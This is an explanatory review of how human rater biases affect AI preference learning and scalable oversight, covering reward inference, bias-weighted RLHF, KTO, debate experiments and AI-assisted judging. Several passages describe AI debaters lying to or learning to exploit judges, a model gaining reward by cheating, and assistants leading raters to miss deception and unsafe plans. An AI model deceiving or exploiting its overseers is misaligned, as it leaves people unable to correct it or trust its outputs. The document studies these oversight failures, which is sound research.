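No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how much harm an imperfect one does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and had a system infer their preferences. When the system wrongly treated a systematically biased person as noisy-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength.

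Irrational people were sometimes easier to learn from than rational ones. A perfectly rational person who prefers cake picks it every time, whether her preference is slight or strong. A noisy-rational person picks it 60% of the time if it is worth 0.41 more to her and 98% of the time if it is worth 4 more, so how often she errs shows how strong her preference is.

Systematic biases can also help a system work out what people want. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whether or not they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake when they cared a lot about speed, and merged when they didn't. The system had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. It gained about half of the information it needed from the short-sighted drivers and almost none from the others. For seven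 of the eight kinds of irrationality, inference was more accurate with at least one strength of the bias than with perfect rationality.

This is encouraging, but the system had to know the bias to benefit from it, and all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real people because, to check an inference about someone's preferences, researchers would need to know those preferences, and they would have to infer them from behaviour or reports that might also be biased.

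Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred preferences. In the worst case it can. But their worst case changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points that the system happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under milder conditions, they prove that

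$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the average squared difference between the inferred preferences $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, KL measures how far the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ is from $\tilde\pi$, the behaviour the model predicts for someone with her true preferences. The number $c$ is larger when choices identify preferences more precisely. The main condition is, roughly, that making an option more valuable never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. Many natural biases satisfy this, though not all. When the condition holds, a more accurate model of people puts a tighter limit on the error.

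The cake example shows what the theorem can and can't do. Suppose temptation adds 1 to cake's pull, but the system's model leaves it out. The model predicts that someone with her true preferences would pick cake 36% of the time, but she picks it 60% of the time. That moderate error is enough to make the system conclude that she prefers cake. But a developer can't calculate the gap between 36% and 60% without already knowing her true preferences, and the model appears to fit her choices perfectly.

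### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

A new method applies some of these ideas to language models. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that RLHF normally uses the same value of $\alpha$ for every comparison, as if raters were equally reliable all the time. They give each comparison its own value instead:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D_i)}}.$$

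Here $D_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ and the steepness $k$ are settings, which were 0.4 and 30 in the main experiment. With these values, the weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range of $D_i$ around 0.4. A choice with a 20% chance of being biased gets a weight of nearly 1, and one with a 50% chance gets about 0.05.

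Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights, the reward model learns to score the biased answer 1.1 higher than the correct one. If the three biased choices get a weight of 0.05, it learns to score the correct answer about 2.5 higher.

The adjustment has to depend on which answer the rater chose, not only on whether the question is tricky. If all four choices had a weight of 0.05, the reward model would still favour the biased answer. It would learn a larger gap, because a 3-to-1 majority among raters treated as unreliable implies a strong preference. In a test on a smaller dataset, adjusting by question alone gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than ordinary training, while adjusting by the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

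The main experiment used Malberg and colleagues' tests of cognitive biases. The researchers reduced each test to a choice between the least biased option, which they counted as correct, and the most biased one. They then created artificial ratings that usually ranked the biased option higher. Before training, the model picked the correct option 42.4% of the time.

| Biased ratings for every correct one | Correct answers after ordinary training | With adjusted weights |
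|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training on ratings with a 3-to-1 lean produced a model that was wrong 98% of the time, an amplification that the mathematics of RLHF predicts. The adjusted weights prevented this, and the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

The method works only where the judging model can recognise the bias. The judge in this experiment was a small model that picked out the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. On the 21 biases where it was more than 85% accurate, adjusted weights raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but on the four where its accuracy was close to chance, they raised it by at most 1 point. The researchers also relied on labelled examples, both to choose $\theta$ and $k$ and to correct the judge. For each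 bias, they checked the judge against 20 labelled examples and reversed its choices if it tended to get them backwards.

The method doesn't model temptation or anchoring the way Evans and colleagues model temptation. When the judge flags a choice, the system treats that choice as nearly meaningless and learns mainly from the raters the judge agrees with. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random weights, but training directly on the judge's verdicts would be a more demanding comparison. If that worked as well, the raters would be contributing very little.

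It is also unclear how well the method would work with real raters. Each of these questions had an answer the researchers counted as correct, but a rater comparing two pieces of advice may have reasons the judge has no access to. A judge that shares a bias with the raters is also unlikely to flag it.

### When is a tendency a bias, and when is it a value?

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. They reply that they allow this only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That is a good defence for some biases, such as the one shown by the Linda problem, which is one of their examples. People read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be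 right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so correcting the mistake doesn't override anything people care about.

The cake case is harder because preferring cake isn't an error of logic. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a theoretical paper on how people choose what to find out, considers someone whose preferences change between making a plan and acting on it. If they changed because she gave in to temptation, her earlier preferences seem the better guide to her welfare. If they changed because she fell ill or had a child, her later preferences seem the better guide. A system that saw only the plan and the action couldn't tell these cases apart.

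A natural test is whether she would stand by the choice after thinking about it with the facts in front of her. This works well for temptation and simple mistakes. But the Twitter users who wanted fewer tweets from the other side showed that reflection doesn't remove everything an observer might call a bias. People also disagree about what reflection requires. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them.

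Loss aversion, for example, could be either a bias or a real preference. In the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a typical person values a gain of $z$ at $z^{0.88}$ and a loss of the same size at $-2.25\,z^{0.88}$. She would want a chance of winning about \$250 before she accepted an equal chance of losing \$100 (ignoring the way people distort probabilities). Someone who turns down many small, favourable bets for this reason will probably end up poorer. But if losing \$100 upsets her more than winning \$100 pleases her, a system that ignored this would leave out something she cares about.

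Some of the methods that developers use to train language models have a similar shape, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *KTO*. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers then designed a method of their own from prospect theory. It needs only a label that says whether an answer is good or bad, and it makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

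$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\kappa(r - z_0))\big] & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\kappa(r - z_0)) & \text{for a bad answer.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer, $z_0$ is a reference point based on how far the policy has moved overall, and $\kappa$ sets the steepness of the curve. If $\lambda_U$ is larger than $\lambda_D$, bad answers count for more than good ones, just as people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

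The method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even though it learns from good-or-bad labels, which contain less information than comparisons. In a test judged by GPT-4, training methods with a human-like shape did at least as well as two methods without it, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

The formula describes how much each example affects training. A model trained with it needn't be cautious about money, and its use doesn't show that loss aversion is a value or that it is good for a system to have it. The shape of the curve may work for reasons unrelated to psychology. For instance, the curve is flat at both ends, so answers that the model already treats as very likely or very unlikely have little further effect. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a different training method, notes that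 developers can also adjust the two weights to cope with having far more examples of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single shape is best for every purpose.

### Using stated principles instead

Another response is to rely less on observed behaviour. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should, where possible, give systems explicit principles instead of fitting them to what people do. They think people are fairly good at stating rules of rational choice but bad at following them.

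Their case comes largely from survey research, which has long dealt with similar problems. The people who give feedback are rarely a representative sample, and those who decline to give it may differ from those who agree. Respondents tend to agree with statements and to favour the first or last item on a list. What researchers measure may only loosely reflect the concept they care about. Collecting more data reduces ordinary sampling error, but it doesn't reduce any of these problems. Once a developer has trained a model on such data, the biases are hard to separate from everything else the model has learnt.

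Rodemann and colleagues criticise what they call naive alignment to behaviour, but they accept that stated principles can draw on observations. They also support adjusting a system in response to people's behaviour after release, when developers can more easily see what each change does.

Their argument is strongest for cases like the Linda problem, where a developer can require a system to obey the laws of probability without asking how often people obey them. The argument is weaker where the question is what someone values, since no rule of rational choice determines whether she should have the cake or the salad. To apply a principle such as "respect what people would choose on reflection", the system has to predict what she would choose, which requires evidence about her and a model of how she errs. The people who write the principles may be less tired than a rater at the end of a shift,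 but they have their own politics and blind spots, and there are far fewer of them to disagree with each other.

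## Can help from AI make human judges more reliable?

A developer could help people judge better instead of correcting their judgements afterwards. It is often easier to check a flaw that someone has pointed out than to find it. A rater with three minutes can't read a long passage, but she can read the one sentence in it that contradicts an answer, if an AI assistant quotes it to her. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight, because they hope the methods will still work when AI systems know much more than the people supervising them. An assistant might criticise an answer, or two assistants might argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. But the assistants are AI systems too, so a judge who relies on them may adopt their mistakes.

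### Debate as an amplifier

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell illustrate debate with the example of someone choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She only has to follow the exchange, without knowing either fact beforehand. Developers would train both AIs to win such debates, much as they train systems to win at Go. They hope that honesty would be the winning strategy, because an opponent could expose a false claim.

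Whether AI help makes human judges more reliable depends on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, debate could make her verdicts better than any she would reach alone. If she accepts whatever fits the bias, the debaters will learn to exploit it, and her verdicts will get worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they don't know which side of the threshold people are on. They argue that only experiments on people can settle this. The experiments would also need skilled debaters, because a judge who catches a clumsy liar might still be fooled by a practised one.

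In one of their informal trials, an honest debater and a liar debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

### What happens when people judge AI debates

Most early experiments with AI debaters gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

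Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In both studies, judges did worse with the adviser than with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions a likely reason. In an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to bring up.

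None of this work tested judges who already had strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after an exchange with GPT-4o, participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions two copies of the model debated the claim, and in another 448 a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

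| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. Its advantage over the adviser was large among mainstream judges, mainly because the adviser misled them so often. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

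When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in about 60% of sessions. Judges gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. If motivated reasoning had been the main problem, we would expect them to resist an adviser who contradicted them, but giving in too easily was the greater danger. Motivated reasoning may still have affected the judges, since someone can distrust the official account of the pandemic without caring much about cloth masks. A claim that sceptics are known for rejecting would be a harder test.

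The adviser is also a weak baseline for evaluating debate. A person who always deferred to it would be right half the time, and most people wouldn't use a real assistant that was wrong that often. These experiments are better evidence that one-sided persuasion is dangerous than that debate works better than an ordinary chatbot.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 people, on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They chose between two more specific statements, then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or heard from a single adviser, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the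 adviser.

The 16-point gain overstates the effect of debate because the debate group happened to start well below chance. If its members had ignored the debate and flipped a coin, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The final gap of roughly 9 points between the two groups is a better measure of what debate added, and an accuracy of 57.6% is still too low to rely on.

Pooling the judges' answers helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues recalculated the results as group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. The weighting made sense here because confident judges were more often right. Accuracy was 61% across the pooled sample and 74% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Discussion was less useful, with accuracy staying at about 62–63% in a separate condition where people talked the debate over afterwards. The same study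 found that debate didn't consistently help when the judges were weaker language models.

The debaters in these human trials were ordinary models that nobody had trained to persuade these particular judges, so the trials don't meet Irving and Askell's condition about skilled debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Training could teach debaters to exploit this and enlarge the advantage, just as it enlarges a slight preference for agreement.

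Training against AI judges has had mixed results so far. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found that debaters improved the judge's accuracy on mathematics but also learnt to exploit the judge. Another found that a model trained through debate was less likely to gain reward by cheating than a model given ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

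Most help is simpler than a debate, which takes time to read. Shi and colleagues, whose comparison of human and AI errors was discussed at the start, also tested whether two of these simpler kinds made people better judges. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on the same questions, some of which asked whether a model was lying or a plan was unsafe. As before, the human figures are for committees of three.

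They measure what people can contribute with two quantities:

$$\Omega = \Pr(\text{people right, model wrong}), \qquad R = \Pr(\text{people wrong, model right}).$$

They call $\Omega$ the opportunity and $R$ the risk. The opportunity is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and the human gets right. A referee who always picked a right answer when either side had one would score the model's accuracy plus $\Omega$. For Sonnet and unaided people, that is 65.3% plus 12.7%, or 78.0%.

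For the first kind of help, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from deferring to its top answer. For the second, Google's Gemini divided the question into subtasks, completed the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
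|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much worse at the questions where a supervisor is most useful. With candidate answers, the opportunity for a supervisor to help fell from 12.7% of questions to about 7%. For unsafe detailed plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Accuracy rose for safe plans.

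A better model could make this harder to see. At the rates in the table, candidate answers raise overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 69% of questions, and Sonnet was right on 65%. If the same gains and losses held for a model that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points. A developer would probably conclude that the help had worked, even though people would still be catching far fewer of the remaining mistakes.

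Hiding the model's confidence evidently wasn't enough to keep raters independent. On the questions about lying models, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so they may have found the same one persuasive, perhaps because of the reason Sonnet gave for it. The subtasks also left raters little to do. On the questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in most sessions.

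These results have several limitations. Shi and colleagues tested the conditions in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so they call the comparisons observational. They also sorted the questions by the answers the models gave alone, which could differ from the advice that raters saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they advised people. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one such set, and an assistant with web search might have done less harm. The average also hides some successes, since both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about when different groups should be treated differently.

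The researchers also had a program choose between the human and the model, based mostly on how confident each was. Choosing well could have improved accuracy, but the program couldn't do so reliably. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than using whichever of the two was more accurate.

### When several helpers make the same mistake

A developer might respond by combining answers from more assistants but, as with human raters, shared mistakes would remain. On the test questions in Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet and Gemini were wrong together about 25% of the time, while a committee of unaided people and either model were wrong together about 21–22% of the time. The committee was therefore a better check on either model than the other model was.

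Help from AI could reverse this. Based on the figures in the table, Sonnet and the people given its candidate answers were both wrong on the same questions about 28% of the time. These people seem to have been a slightly worse check on Sonnet than Gemini would have been, although the figures for the people and for Gemini come from somewhat different sets of questions.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors are a particular danger when AI agents produce a whole body of safety research. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system is safe, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. But if one shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and its failure would undermine every paper, the chance that all ten mislead is at least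 10%. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

Agents with the same training data and reward model are likely to share such weaknesses. Debate doesn't obviously solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into steps that a person can check, whereas here the judge has to decide how much the pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without experimental evidence of how often it happens. They suggest testing it on problems where experts know the answer but the judges don't.

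The debate experiments don't test what happens when both debaters are wrong, because the researchers always assigned one debater the right answer. If two copies of a model believed the same falsehood and could choose which answers to defend, they might both defend it or argue for two different wrong answers, and the judge would have no correct answer to choose.

### What separates useful help from deference

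The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse on decision tasks and tended to do better on creative tasks, such as writing, though far fewer experiments covered creative tasks. The combination also did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

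Oversight falls on the unfavourable side of both patterns, because judging an AI's output is a decision, and developers want help with it mainly where the AI is becoming better than the human judge. The results for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code, fit these patterns. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved people's performance, but people using it did no better than the model alone.

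What the assistant shows seems to matter a good deal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind in which people relied too much on an assistant that gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. A rater who sees only evidence has to reach her own verdict instead of accepting the assistant's. She can still be misled if the assistant selects the evidence badly, but she can at least see what her conclusion rests on.

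Seeing more than one answer isn't enough by itself to make people reliable judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two best answers to questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Unlike in Shi and colleagues' study, people didn't become less accurate where the model was wrong, but they still adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

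Debate did better than a list of candidates, although both show the judge rival answers. This may be because each item on a list comes only with a reason to believe it, whereas in a debate somebody also gives reasons not to. It may also be because the right answer was always present in the debates. The experiments described here do not separate these explanations. If criticism is what helps, developers could add a critic to almost any assistant. If the debates worked because researchers supplied the right answer, they will help less with questions that nobody can answer in advance.

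Breaking a question into parts can also leave out what the rater most needs to judge. Shi and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues found this approach helped with some factual and reading tasks but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously, so a rater could answer every part correctly without considering that question.

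Shi and colleagues propose two approaches to test next. One is to show people evidence without a verdict, and the other is to ask for their own judgement first, which had mixed results among the supervisors discussed earlier. They want researchers to try both on answers that the model is confident about but gets wrong. These cases are the hardest to reach in practice, because a system that sends people only the questions it is unsure of will never show them these errors.
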